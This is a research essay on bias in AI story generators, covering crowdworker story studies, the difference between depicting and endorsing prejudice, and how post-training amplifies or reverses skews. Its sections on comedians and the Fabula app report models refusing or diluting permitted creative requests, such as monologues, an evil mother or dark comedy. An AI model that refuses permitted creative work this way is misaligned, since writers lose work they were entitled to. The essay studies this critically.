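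The method requires what Hartman calls narrative restraint, which means refusing to fill the gaps or give the story a satisfying end. She describes a scene in which one girl holds the other, who is dying, and then rejects it because she wrote it to console herself. She also admits that her essay repeats some of the violence she writes against, because it uses the girl's life to teach a lesson.

None of this suggests that the records are better for being biased. Hartman treats their bias as a loss that nobody can repair, and she works against it. Her method also requires restraint, while story generators tend to fill in whatever a request leaves out. A chatbot asked for the story of Venus would probably write the comforting scene that Hartman rejected.

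Rosner brought the idea into design. *Critical Fabulations* (Boeva, 2018), a review of Rosner's book of the same name and an interview with her, explains that she uses the term for storytelling that changes how designed things come about and what they do in the world. One of her examples is the women who wove wires into core memory, an early form of computer storage, for NASA's Apollo missions. Historians of technology knew of these women, but they received much less recognition than the men. Rosner and the quilter Helen Remick made a quilt based on the women's work.

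Rosner's task was gentler than Hartman's, because Rosner could recover a neglected history from evidence, while Hartman had to imagine one that nobody can recover. Halperin and Lukin's version of the idea is gentler still. When they write that crowdworkers "fabulated" stories about builders, they mean little more than that the workers made up stories from someone's viewpoint, and they leave out the warning about filling gaps.

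### A hundred stories from twenty sets of pictures

Halperin and Lukin wanted to learn how people invent stories from pictures before anyone trained a program on those stories. They hired writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and limited the work to people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Seventy-three people wrote 100 stories, five for each of 20 sets of three pictures.

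Half the sets were good-quality photographs from Flickr. A small ground robot took the other half during search-and-rescue experiments. Its pictures showed a dim, unfinished building with scattered household objects and no people. They are especially useful for studying bias because the writers invented every character in those stories.

The writers saw one picture at a time. For each, they listed what stood out and described the scene factually. They began a story after the second picture, continued it after the third, and then gave it a title. They couldn't go back and change earlier answers, so they had to improvise. The instructions told them to be creative and have fun.

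Halperin and Lukin then read all the stories closely in four rounds, looking for patterns. They found five themes and turned each into a criterion for story generators:

| Criterion | What it asks of a generator or its training stories | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creative | Imagine things beyond what the pictures show | Collecting stories |
| Expressive | Use sound, smell, touch and taste as well as sight | Collecting stories |
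| Responsible | Recognise the biases in the stories | Collecting and labelling stories |
| Reliable | Give objects and characters believable roles | Generating stories |
| Grounded | Keep the plot connected to the pictures and their mood | Generating stories |

Five writers treated a potted plant in the corner of one robot picture differently. One didn't notice it, and another listed it but left it out of the story. In the third writer's story, the plant makes a mother picture her future home. In the fourth, a man waiting for his house to be finished puts the plant by a window to make the place feel like his own. In the fifth, the plant is Diane, a member of a building crew that takes her to every job. Halperin and Lukin praise Diane because the story stretches reality without breaking it. Their example of failure is a Microsoft program that, given a picture of a giraffe by a harbour, wrote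 that there was "no sign of life".

### Three layers of bias

Halperin and Lukin found bias in what writers recognised, whose viewpoint they took and how they cast their characters.

One robot picture showed an Iron Man poster with Arabic writing. A writer who recognised the Arabic added an investor from Dubai to the story. Another mentioned only Iron Man and wrote about the morning after a drunken party. A third had the narrator admit to not understanding the language. Halperin and Lukin count all of these as linguistic or cultural bias, but calling them all bias explains little. Being unable to read Arabic is a gap in knowledge. It could lead to a stereotype, but so could recognising the script, if a writer thinks of a rich investor whenever Arabic appears.

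Halperin and Lukin's main example of viewpoint is a pair of stories about the same desert landscape, which they read as two sides of American history, one Indigenous and one colonial. In the first, the Sioux have driven white settlers out of part of Arizona and returned to their traditional life. While looking for buffalo, they see dozens of white people "marching like zombies" towards a huge relic. In the second, a president sends in jets, and a pilot mentions the Lewis and Clark trail, named after two explorers the US government sent west in 1804.

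The contrast is real, but both sides of it are weaker than presented. A president and a place name are weak evidence of a colonial perspective in what appears to be a thriller. A story told from the side of a marginalised group can still be full of an outsider's ideas about that group, and the Sioux story puts a people of the northern Plains in Arizona and gives them horses and buffalo much as an old western might. Nobody knows whether its author was Indigenous.

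The way these stories cast their characters comes closest to the stereotypes that auditors of story generators look for. In *The Lazy Workman*, a builder takes off his shoes and watches television, then turns it off when he hears his boss's car. In another story, a contractor slacks off and plans to fool his client. In *The New Office*, a female manager is excited about her new room but delays the workers by constantly asking when they will finish. Bob, the hero of another story, finds signs of a squatter and reports them to the building's owner. In *A Job Not Finished*, the writer worries that a "wandering thief" will take the tools from an empty building, and that "any number of homeless people might discover it".

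Halperin and Lukin contrast the nagging manager with *Tabitha's Project*. Tabitha renovates a building herself, including the drywall, to turn it into a branch of a secret worldwide club that saves turtles.

In the published examples, Tabitha and the contractor who fools his client came from the same three photographs, so the pictures can't explain the difference between them. The anthology also has hard-working builders as well as lazy ones. The crew that carries Diane from job to job does so because the tree encourages them to do their best work. Halperin and Lukin write that authors "repeatedly" cast builders as lazy, but they don't count how many did, or how many cast them as conscientious. The stories are good evidence that people bring class and gender stereotypes to an empty room, but they can't show how often this happens.

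Halperin and Lukin found no racial bias, and they suspect this is because so few of the pictures showed people. That is a reasonable explanation, but the robot's pictures showed no people, and writers still invented lazy builders and thieves for them.

### What the anthology leaves untested

Halperin and Lukin assumed that a generator trained on these stories would pick up their biases, but they didn't train one. The assumption is plausible, but a hundred stories are far too few to train a modern model and would be a tiny part of any large collection. Post-training could also change the pattern. They closely examine only one generated story, the one about the giraffe, and its problem is that it ignores the picture.

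The researchers also lack information about the writers' backgrounds. They included a survey but couldn't make the writers complete it, so they have no results to report. This matters because they argue that a storyteller's position affects the story. They can't say whether the people who wrote about lazy builders had ever worked on a building site, or whether Tabitha's author was a woman. They acknowledge the problem and recommend recruiting writers through a service designed for representative samples.

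A larger gap is that the study never tests whether bias helps people create new work. Nobody used a biased story from the anthology to make something new. Many of the liveliest inventions, such as Diane or the troll who jumps out of the bushes to discuss an extended car warranty, have no obvious connection with prejudice. Bias and creativity appear in the same anthology, but that doesn't mean one produced the other. To test the claim, researchers could give some writers a stereotyped story and others a less stereotyped one, ask both groups to write a story in response, and have readers judge the results without knowing which group wrote them.

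### Declining to solve bias while filtering it out

In their discussion, Halperin and Lukin say they do not call for "solving" narrative bias. They quote the line about tilting it and ask people to keep questioning whose side a story takes and who loses out as a result. They advise developers to collect several stories about each set of pictures from different people, and to have generators produce several stories too.

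They also advise developers to mark problematic stories so that a model can learn from them what to avoid, or to remove them from future datasets. They say the purpose is to keep narrative biases out of story generation, which sounds a lot like trying to solve the problem.

The two positions are compatible if "not solving" means only that no story is free of a viewpoint. A developer can accept that and still keep contempt for homeless people out of the training stories, just as an editor can reject a cruel story without believing that any story is neutral. This is probably the most charitable reading, and it fits their advice to gather many perspectives.

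Halperin and Lukin can't both keep prejudice out of the generator and hold the stronger idea that bias is creative material for its users. In their table of criteria, responsibility applies when developers collect and label stories, before the generator has written anything. An artist who wants to explore the generator's stereotypes comes later, and would find fewer of them if the filter worked.

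Labelling is easier to defend than removal. A developer who labels *The Lazy Workman* instead of deleting it keeps both the story and a record of the judgement against it. The developer can then train one model to avoid the story, keep it available for a researcher or a novelist, and let others dispute the label. They might well dispute it, because the scene of a man in his socks listening for his boss's car is also comic. Developers could also build different generators for different people. A family's bedtime-story program and an artist's research tool don't need the same training stories, although many people now use the same general-purpose chatbot for both.

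Judging stories one by one also misses patterns across a collection. A developer could remove every story that looks offensive on its own and still have a collection that never shows builders thinking or managers lifting anything.

### What "generative" could mean

The claim that bias can be "generative" is easier to judge when the word has a definite meaning. In the examples so far, people use bias productively by revealing it, inverting it or adding more perspectives.

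A biased output can **reveal** a stereotype that someone hadn't noticed. "He is president" does this for the translator, and an audit does it more systematically with thousands of stories. This is the most secure meaning, because the output leads to new knowledge. But someone has to compare outputs to see the pattern, and a child who hears one story about a girl in a garden can't do that. Seeing the bias also gives people a reason to correct it, so revealing bias supports the case for reducing it.

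A writer can **invert** a stereotype by making the woman on the building site the one who puts up the drywall, or the white visitors the strange and mindless ones. Readers enjoy a reversal partly because they recognize the stereotype behind it. But they already know the stereotype from films, books and other people, so the reversal can work without a biased generator, or without any generator, as it did for Tabitha's author. Inversion can also leave the original assumption in place, as in the AI-generated comics where an optometrist fails like the truck driver but gets a better excuse.

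**Multiplying** perspectives means telling the same events from several sides, and the anthology supports this meaning best. Five people looked at the same plant, and each did something different with it. But prejudice matters least here. The set of stories is rich because the writers have different viewpoints, and it would be just as rich if none of them showed contempt for anyone.

It is also harder to get varied perspectives from a generator than from people. Halperin and Lukin got variety by asking different writers, but someone who asks one model for five stories draws five times from the same probabilities. In the animal stories that Finkley and colleagues studied, 2.2% of the generated ones had a feminine character, compared with feminine pronouns in 13.4% of the human ones. If each story is an independent draw, the chance that at least one story in five has a feminine character is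 about 11% for the models (1 − 0.978⁵) and about 51% for the human writers (1 − 0.866⁵). Asking for more stories helps, but a strong skew remains. The person would have to ask for particular perspectives, and would need to know already which ones are missing.

### Which biases to keep

Klenk (2025) makes the case more carefully in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, a chapter for an encyclopedia of applied ethics. He argues that the goal should be to distinguish biases that serve creativity, style and cultural specificity from those that perpetuate injustice, not to eliminate bias entirely. He adds that generative AI makes choices about representation easier to see, since many people can test and contest a system's outputs, and developers can respond. But he also warns that people tend to experience the output as if a person had written it, which may make a biased portrayal more believable.

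This improves on the claim that bias may be generative, because it accounts for some biases having no merit. But it offers no test for telling those biases from the useful ones. The same feature can belong on both lists, like the deserts in stories for Egyptian families. The nagging manager could be a sharp comic portrait or a tired joke about women in charge.

Matched prompts offer a partial test. If a generator makes builders idle about as often as it makes architects idle, the idleness is a matter of style. If the idleness depends on the job, it is a stereotype. The test lets people at least measure a pattern across many stories, rather than judge a single story, on which they will disagree. They must still decide which differences between groups are unjust, and the test is little help to a novelist writing only one book.

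An earlier proposal has writers examine bias as they write. In *Learning to Listen*, an opinion paper for a storytelling workshop, Kasunic and Kaufman (2018) warned that AI storytellers would inherit the bias in human stories and make it worse. A generator might learn that straight white men make the best heroes and that people of colour belong in supporting roles. They wanted researchers to put more effort into software that helps people tell their own stories, by pointing out possible stereotypes and amplifying marginalised or misrepresented voices. The software might also play a character who answers back. One screenwriter they interviewed had rewritten a major scene because an actress said she couldn't imagine doing what the script required.

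This is a practical way of working with bias, since the writer finds the stereotype while there is still time to cut it, keep it or turn it into something else. It doesn't need a biased generator, because the bias is the writer's own. Kasunic and Kaufman didn't build the software, and their interviews with 14 novelists, actors, game designers and other people who create characters show why it would be difficult to build. Some kept to characters like themselves, while others wrote about people unlike themselves and worried about insulting them. One had sat on a panel about people of colour in television that disagreed over whether an actor of any race should be able to play such a character, or whether the character should be steeped in a particular social identity. Anyone building a program to flag inauthentic characters would have to choose between these views.

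## The case for protecting the range of fiction

A program that flags stereotypes also has to allow for characters the writer wants readers to hate. A novel about a segregated town needs people who believe in segregation, and a children's story about bullying needs a bully who says cruel things. People who want to protect the range of fiction fear that a generator built to avoid offence will stop producing prejudiced, wicked or merely unpleasant characters.

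Some groups of characters could lose more range than others. If developers worry most about insulting women, old people or ethnic minorities, a model may end up writing only admirable characters from those groups. Grandmothers who are never spiteful, for example, would also be a stereotype. The murderers, liars and fools, who often have the best lines, would then come from whichever groups nobody worries about offending.

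Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, point out that OpenAI trains its models to refuse certain requests involving harassment, extremism, hate and self-harm, although many novels and films are about these subjects and people use stories to work through difficult experiences. They also mention that research on a collection of self-published novels counted flirtation as toxic language, along with anything sexual, threatening or insulting, and they say a novel without these would be rather dull.

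### Depicting a prejudice and endorsing it

Depicting a prejudice means showing somebody holding it or acting on it, while endorsing it means inviting the reader to share it. Here are two invented stories about a pedlar.

> "Pedlars are thieves," said the miller. "Dirty, sly and idle." That night his silver spoon went missing. The villagers searched the pedlar's pack, found the spoon and drove him out. Nobody in the village lost anything again.

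> "Pedlars are thieves," said the miller. "Dirty, sly and idle." That night his silver spoon went missing. The villagers searched the pedlar's pack, found nothing and drove him out anyway. In spring the miller found the spoon behind the flour bin. He put it in his pocket and told nobody.

The miller uses the same four stereotyped words in both stories. He turns out to be right in the first, and the reader can be glad the pedlar has gone, but in the second he is wrong and hides it.

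A program that counts stereotyped words would find four in each story and couldn't distinguish between them. The stories differ in where the spoon turns up, and "spoon" wouldn't be on a list of offensive words. Deleting the miller's speech would barely change the first story, which would still have a thieving pedlar, but the second would lose the prejudice it criticises. A filter that works on words could therefore do more damage to the story that attacks the stereotype than to the one that repeats it.

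The philosopher Berys Gaut explains what separates such stories. According to *Fatal Prescription*, a paper on his argument, he holds that a work usually shows its attitude by prescribing responses to the events it describes. The first pedlar story prescribes relief and the second prescribes contempt for the miller. Gaut also holds that a reprehensible attitude makes a work worse as art, which other philosophers dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* sets out their positions, but the distinction between depicting and endorsing doesn't depend on who is right.

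The distinction can be hard to apply. Some people think that Bret Easton Ellis's novel *American Psycho* was meant to be ironic about its subject but fails to convey the irony. A writer can also use disapproval as cover, for instance by letting a villain make witty remarks about foreigners for most of a story and punishing him only at the end.

Software that screens online comments has a similar problem. Someone who quotes an insult to object to it mentions the insult without using it. According to *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), programs that miss this difference can censor people who are answering hateful speech, but teaching them the distinction helps. The paper also warns that harmful comments written as counterspeech could get through. Word lists are weak, but other programs may be able to judge a story. A language model could probably work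 out where the spoon was and what that shows about the miller, though it would make mistakes with subtler stories.

### A default that nobody chose

There is a good reply to the argument from depiction. A novelist who writes a bigot can explain what the bigot is doing in the book, and readers can hold the novelist responsible. But when a parent asks for a story about a village and gets the first pedlar story, no author has decided to show a prejudice for a purpose. The generator made the pedlar a thief because pedlars often steal in its training stories, so nobody can explain what purpose his thieving serves.

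This means artistic freedom can't be used to defend stereotypes that nobody requested. It is a much weaker objection to a writer who asks for a bigoted character, because that writer has chosen the character and can answer for it. A developer could reasonably correct the model's default output and still let writers ask for something nastier.

Many requests fall between these cases. Someone who asks for a crime story has asked for a criminal but hasn't specified the criminal's class or nationality. The reply also applies to blandness, because if a model makes every unspecified grandmother kind, no author chose that either. The developer may have chosen a general rule against insulting people without considering how it would affect such characters.

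### What comedians and television scripts showed

Professional writers were complaining about cautious models by 2023. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) reports on three-hour workshops with 20 comedians who already used AI, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and ten online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and discussed the results. On average, they rated the programs 54.6 out of 100 for creative support, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. The paper likens the material to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

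One comedian asked an AI model for a monologue about Asian women and got a reply about respect and inclusion instead. Another then pointed out that the model had agreed to write a monologue from the perspective of a white man. A third couldn't get the model to work with the phrase "white supremacy" and had to find other words. A writer of dark comedy said the model stopped helping because it seemed to treat the material as a sign of suicidal intent.

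The comparison between the two monologues is striking, but the requests weren't matched. One was for jokes about a group and the other was for one person's perspective, and the researchers didn't repeat them under controlled conditions. They had also expected complaints about stereotypes, censorship and blandness, and asked about these subjects in the discussions.

The comedians' better argument was that moderation came too early. Comedians often begin with a joke that is wrong or cruel and then decide whether to soften it, turn it against someone more powerful or throw it away. If a program refuses to write the first draft, they can't make that choice. Mirowski and colleagues distinguish offensive language from harmful speech on similar grounds, since a word that is abusive in one setting can be a form of resistance in another. But they also give the counterargument that comedians answer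 to an audience and may belong to the group they joke about, while a model can do neither.

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested a filter on a much larger scale in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*. They collected plot summaries of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular American television shows, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 9,927 scripts from them. They ran these scripts, and real scripts from 81 of the shows, through OpenAI's moderation filter for developers. The filter flagged 69.1% of the real scripts, but only 18.6% of those by GPT-3.5 and 17.2% of those by GPT-4. It even flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, which allows all but younger children.

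The gap between real and generated scripts suggests that the models had already removed the difficult material, but part of the gap may come from length. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the generated ones averaged 576 in a pilot test, so a real script had about twenty times as much text that could set off the filter. A flag also didn't always mean a refusal, because ChatGPT at the time showed a warning for some violations and hid the text for others.

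Violence was by far the most common problem, and scores for hate were very low in both real and generated scripts. The audit therefore gives more support to the worry about losing wicked characters than to the worry about losing prejudiced ones. The researchers also looked for differences between social groups, but had too few episodes to reach a conclusion. But Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) note in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* that automated filters have a history of wrongly flagging text by and about marginalised people, and that generators now use such filters.

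### Fabula and the grandmother who couldn't be sassy

The models in those studies are old, but writers in a newer study still have both complaints. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that Google DeepMind built for fiction writers. Piotr Mirowski also worked on the comedy workshops.

Fabula plans a story before writing it. It prompts a language model to invent characters, give each one something to hide, and connect them to a central question, such as whether success matters more than authenticity. The model divides the plot into scenes and each scene into beats, which are passages of a few lines in which something important happens. For every scene, the plan sets out the characters' goal, what they could lose, the obstacle they face, and what the audience should learn and feel. The writer can change the plan or the script at any point and have the model rewrite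 the rest.

The study drew on 42 experts, mostly playwrights, screenwriters, performers and academics. Eighteen gave one-hour interviews about the design, and 25, including one of the interviewees, attended three-hour sessions where they tried the app, completed a survey and discussed the experience. During the study the app ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast version of Google's model.

Many of the writers liked how Fabula handled structure. One thought it was terrific at turning an idea into a workable scene. A playwright planned to steal some of Fabula's lines for a drag queen, and enjoyed a story in which Pinocchio comes out as non-binary through a metaphor about the lines in his wood.

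Bias appeared when writers left details out. One writer deliberately gave no hints about the characters, and the app made them white and middle class. Another avoided describing a character and used gender-neutral terms, but the app kept producing "a 40 something white male". Others got Western names by default. Female characters tended to be timid, quiet or gentle.

Asking for something specific didn't always help. A performer wanted an evil mother, but said the app "refused to make it evil". A comedian and playwright with ties to Kazakhstan wanted an older Central Asian woman to be "kind of sassy", like many women the comedian knew. The model kept making her bland, which the comedian attributed to a fear of offending people. When the comedian asked for a Muslim character, the model supplied a generic Muslim name and added nothing else to the story.

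These cases make it hard to treat bias and blandness as opposite problems. A story generator that can't write an evil mother limits fiction and also stereotypes mothers. Relaxing the safety rules might allow evil mothers again, but characters given no description could still come out white and middle class.

The request for a sassy woman also shows why a developer might hesitate. A sharp-tongued older woman is a familiar comic type, and the same request from someone who had never met a Central Asian woman could produce a lazy caricature. The comedian was drawing on real people, but the model had only the request to go on. Human writers also face this difficulty. A South African screenwriter told the researchers about being very hesitant to write one play because the way its characters speak could either work or come across as offensive.

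It isn't clear that caution about offence made these characters bland. Fabula's developers compared versions of the planner by having a language model score the stories against 63 guidelines, taken mainly from books on writing. One guideline is that characters should have both strengths and weaknesses, which would count against a mother with no redeeming qualities. Others reward consistency, and Mirowski and colleagues admit that such scoring might filter out the absurdities that experienced writers use as a starting point. Interviewees asked for an "absurdity dial". One writer complained that the app didn't understand irony or satire at all, and a story like the second one about the pedlar depends on irony.

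The study doesn't show how common these problems are, because the researchers reported what participants said without counting how many had each problem, and recruited them through their own networks. They were also evaluating their own app and gave the writers no other program for comparison. Fabula has run on newer models since February 2026, so some of the problems may have changed. Still, the complaints came from people who write characters for a living and were trying to get a particular result, which a count of generated words can't measure.

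### Sameness as a bias

One participant in the Fabula sessions worried that a thousand other people might be getting the same story from similar requests. Rettberg and Wigers argue that this sameness is a form of bias, separate from how a story portrays any group.

Two generators could both make half their heroes women, yet one might put them in hundreds of different plots while the other always has them save a village by organising a festival. An audit that counted heroines would score the two equally, but the second generator leaves out nearly everything else a woman might do in a story. It also promotes harmony as the answer to every problem, since its stories are always resolved by a festival that brings everyone together.

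The second generator is close to what Rettberg and Wigers found. In January 2025 they used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, asking for a "1500 word potential" story each time. They compared word frequencies across all 11,800 stories and closely read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli ones, along with samples from many other countries.

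In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city and returns to her small home town. She learns that the community is losing touch with its history, organises an event that revives it, and decides to stay. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train". In the Norwegian stories, a girl or young woman meets a spirit in the forest, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. The girl or woman often restores the balance by bringing the village together. Twenty of these stories are titled "The Whispering Pines". In a story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old traditions, so the heroine organises a festival and teaches them the dances.

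The settings change, but tradition usually prevails and little else happens. Rettberg and Wigers found almost no romance. Even stories about war tend to end in community projects. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals, people around the world support them, and a peace agreement eventually lets them go home. Some Palestinian stories resolve less neatly, and one ends with the conflict still going on. The villains in the Israeli stories are vaguer, such as masked individuals or a developer who wants to build hotels in an olive grove.

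Rettberg and Wigers compare the Norwegian plot with the folktales about Askeladden, the Ash Lad, to show that the plot isn't very Norwegian. Askeladden leaves his family, tricks his opponents, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going back. The contrast is vivid, but recent Norwegian short stories would be a fairer comparison than old folktales.

People also repeat plots when repetition sells. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, an American company known for sentimental television romances. It found that 40% of the main characters return to the small town where they grew up. The generated American stories seem even more alike, since most share the whole plot. But Rettberg and Wigers don't give an exact count, and they didn't read every story.

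The request may have encouraged nostalgia. Someone who asks for "a Norwegian story" seems to want something typically Norwegian, which makes forests and folklore more likely than a divorce in an Oslo flat. Rettberg and Wigers raise the possibility that their prompt caused the similarity, and they tested only one model. Their study is good evidence that a short, vague request can produce the same plot repeatedly, but weaker evidence about what happens when a writer supplies more material. In the Fabula sessions, an Australian rapper found most of the output inspiring and thought this was because they had first put in so much of their own material.

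Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used more detailed prompts in *CASPER in the Machine* and compared the results with stories by people. They took 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum, 50 each in domestic fiction, romance, science fiction or fantasy, and suspense. They used the language model Llama-70B to turn each story into a prompt that could have produced it, then generated 4,400 stories from these prompts with Llama-70B and seven other models.

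The researchers compared the protagonists on eight pairs of opposite labels from literary theory. Llama-70B also chose one label from each pair for every protagonist, including those in its own stories.

| Pair of labels | What the first label means | Generated protagonists compared with human-written ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stylised or natural | Idealised, exaggerated or conventional | More often stylised |
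| Coherent or incoherent | Actions, speech and thoughts fit together | Nearly all coherent in both |
| Whole or fragmentary | The reader gets a complete personality | Nearly all whole in both |
| Literal or symbolic | Stands for nothing beyond the story | Less often literal |
| Complex or simple | Has several traits or desires, which may conflict | Same majority label |
| Transparent or opaque | Thoughts and motives are clear | Nearly all transparent in both |
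| Dynamic or static | Changes during the story | More often dynamic |
| Closed or open | The ending settles the character's fate | Mostly closed, while human-written ones are mostly open |

The clearest difference is in the endings. Most generated stories settle everything about the protagonist, while most of the human ones leave something unresolved. This fits the tidy festivals in the country stories. But the evidence also suggests that people aren't always much more adventurous than models. People and models had the same most common label on the other seven pairs, and the Reddit writers also strongly preferred protagonists who make sense and whose thoughts are clear.

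Brei and colleagues found that generated protagonists change more often than human-written ones, while Rettberg and Wigers saw no character development in the generated stories they studied. The researchers may be counting different things. Brei and colleagues suspect that their result comes from characters whose mood shifts noticeably, for example from sadness to joy. A woman who arrives home exhausted and ends the story at peace could then count as having changed, even if she has learned nothing.

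The method could also hide some of the sameness. Every prompt came from a different human story, so the models started with 200 different human ideas. Eight choices between two labels can describe only 256 kinds of protagonist, and the labels could differ for two stories with the same plot or match for two with different plots. Experts who labelled 100 stories to test the method agreed only moderately (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the automatic labels were less accurate than human ones. The stories were all in English, and the human ones came from a single forum, whose writers may not resemble published novelists.

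None of the eight pairs covers whether a protagonist is good or wicked, which other researchers have tested by having models play villains. A murderer can be coherent, whole and transparent, so a generator could match human writers on all eight pairs without ever producing a bigot or a cruel mother.

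## Whether the bias comes from the training stories

The three views rest on different assumptions about where bias comes from. Halperin and Lukin expect a generator to pick it up from the stories people write, and much of the case for reducing bias rests on the same assumption. People who want to protect the range of fiction tend to blame what developers do later, in post-training. If a generator copies a stereotype from its training stories, a developer can change the stories, but this may make little difference if post-training creates or enlarges the stereotype. In that case, an artist who studies generated stories to learn about human prejudice may partly be studying a company's decisions.

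### Four possible origins

Suppose that 60% of the ship's captains in the training stories are men and 40% are women. A generator could copy this skew, amplify it, reverse it, or acquire a skew that the stories don't have.

Pretraining alone is enough for a model to copy a bias. The model's probabilities then roughly match how often each option appears in the text, so a program that samples in proportion to them makes about 60% of its captains men. The bias needn't come from fiction, though, because the model also learns from news reports, biographies and naval histories that mention captains.

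The program amplifies the bias only if a further step favours whatever is already more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the two probabilities and rescales them, so the men's share becomes 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52, or about 69%. If it always takes the most likely option, every captain is a man, although two in five captains in the training stories were women. Post-training can also increase the skew by changing the probabilities themselves, and the larger skew then remains at temperature 1.

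To reverse the original bias, training has to push against it. Developers might write example answers with many female captains, or the people who compare answers might prefer the ones with women. With enough of this training, most captains in the generated stories will be women.

Post-training can introduce a new skew when it rewards something else. A developer who rewards answers that assume nothing about gender may get stories whose captains have no gender, and one who penalises insults may get stories whose captains are never cowards or drunks.

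The generated stories alone rarely show where a bias came from. A generator that makes 69% of captains men might have learned from stories where 60% were men and exaggerated the skew, from a different collection where 69% were men and copied it, or from one where 80% were men and partly corrected it. A bias can also have more than one origin, as when a model leaves most captains' gender unstated and makes nearly all the others men.

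### How people's ratings change the odds

A mathematical account of amplification comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They start from findings in psychology that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If the people who rate a model's answers share this taste, a rating reflects typicality as well as quality:

rating = quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model) + noise

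The base model is the model after pretraining and before post-training. The probability it assigns to an answer is a measure of how typical that answer is, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness score, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no preference for typical text.

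Preference training then looks for a model that earns high ratings without drifting too far from the base model. Developers set the strength of the penalty for drifting, β. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

(base probability)^γ × e^(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several stories are equally good, the quality term cancels out, leaving each story's base probability raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the most likely stories become even more likely. If α equals β, then γ is 2, which is the squaring in the example of the captains. If α is ten times β, then γ is 11, which would make about 99% of the captains men.

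The same mathematics can reverse a skew. Suppose raters choose a story with a female captain over an equally good one with a male captain 60% of the time. Preference training then multiplies the odds that a captain is a woman by 1.5^(1/β). If women start as 40% of captains, their share rises to 50% when β is 1 and to about 84% when β is 0.2. A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a large majority in the stories.

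Putting the measured values of α into the formula would not reliably predict how many captains will be men. The values come from ratings of helpfulness across general requests, and from the average probability per token instead of the probability of a whole story. The formula also sharpens the probabilities of complete answers, not of single traits. If a base model could write six different stories about male captains, each with a probability of 10%, and one about a female captain with a probability of 40%, squaring these probabilities would give the woman's story 73% of the total. Raters' taste for the familiar therefore favours the most common story, which may not be about the most common kind of character.

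Zhang and colleagues also measured how varied a model's poems were at different stages of post-training, using a 70-billion-parameter model from the openly documented Tulu family. Variety was 45.4% of the maximum for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference training. More than half of the variety was lost before preference training began, so raters' taste in that stage can't explain the whole loss. Training also doesn't always narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match, and that further training on examples can correct both too much and too little variety.

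*Verbalized Sampling* is named after its remedy, in which the user asks for five stories and the probability of each, instead of a single story. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," the published examples all had a woman called Elara vanish from the bed she shared with Liam. With the new request, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapsed at work. The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, although *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as asking for all the answers when a question had many possible ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the stories' variety and quality but didn't count who vanishes and who searches, so their results don't show whether the method weakens stereotypes about women and men.

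### Generated stories beside human ones

Comparing a model's stories with those of human volunteers can suggest where a bias comes from, but the volunteers' stories aren't the ones the model learned from. The model may differ from the volunteers because it amplified a skew in its training stories, or because those stories already differed from the volunteers'.

Early comparisons found evidence of both amplification and copying. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imagined people of different races and genders. They compared some of these descriptions with ones written by people given the same prompt, which asked them to imagine being Black or white and describe themselves. The generated descriptions contained a higher percentage of words from lists of racial stereotypes, but only the listed words that sound neutral or flattering, such as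 "tall" and "athletic". They never included words such as "lazy", "violent" and "criminal", while the human descriptions used a wider range of the listed words.

Sharpening alone wouldn't remove the insulting parts of a stereotype and leave the rest. The pattern would fit a model that had learned racial stereotypes in pretraining and then learned to avoid insults, but Cheng and colleagues compared finished models with people and didn't test each stage of training. Their word lists are also crude. GPT-3.5's white characters had more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black characters did, presumably because the list includes words like "tall" that can describe anyone.

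Comparing generated stories with actual human ones gave a result closer to copying. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) compares about 273,000 stories that Reddit users wrote in response to some 97,000 prompts with about 206,000 written by GPT-3.5. The generated protagonists were more positive and powerful overall than the human-written ones, and less active. But in both sets, female protagonists were more positive, less active and less in control than male ones, with more words about their appearance and fewer about their intellect. The human stories come from a dataset published in 2018, so GPT-3.5 may have trained on some of them, though outsiders can't check. If it did, the study partly compares the model's stories with ones it was trained on.

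Other generated stories have been less traditional than human ones. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) used the myth of Pygmalion, who falls in love with a humanlike figure he has made. In June 2019, 250 American crowdworkers continued a story in which a human creates an artificial human, and either the creator or another person falls in love with it. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 40 stories each from the same openings, which don't mention anyone's gender.

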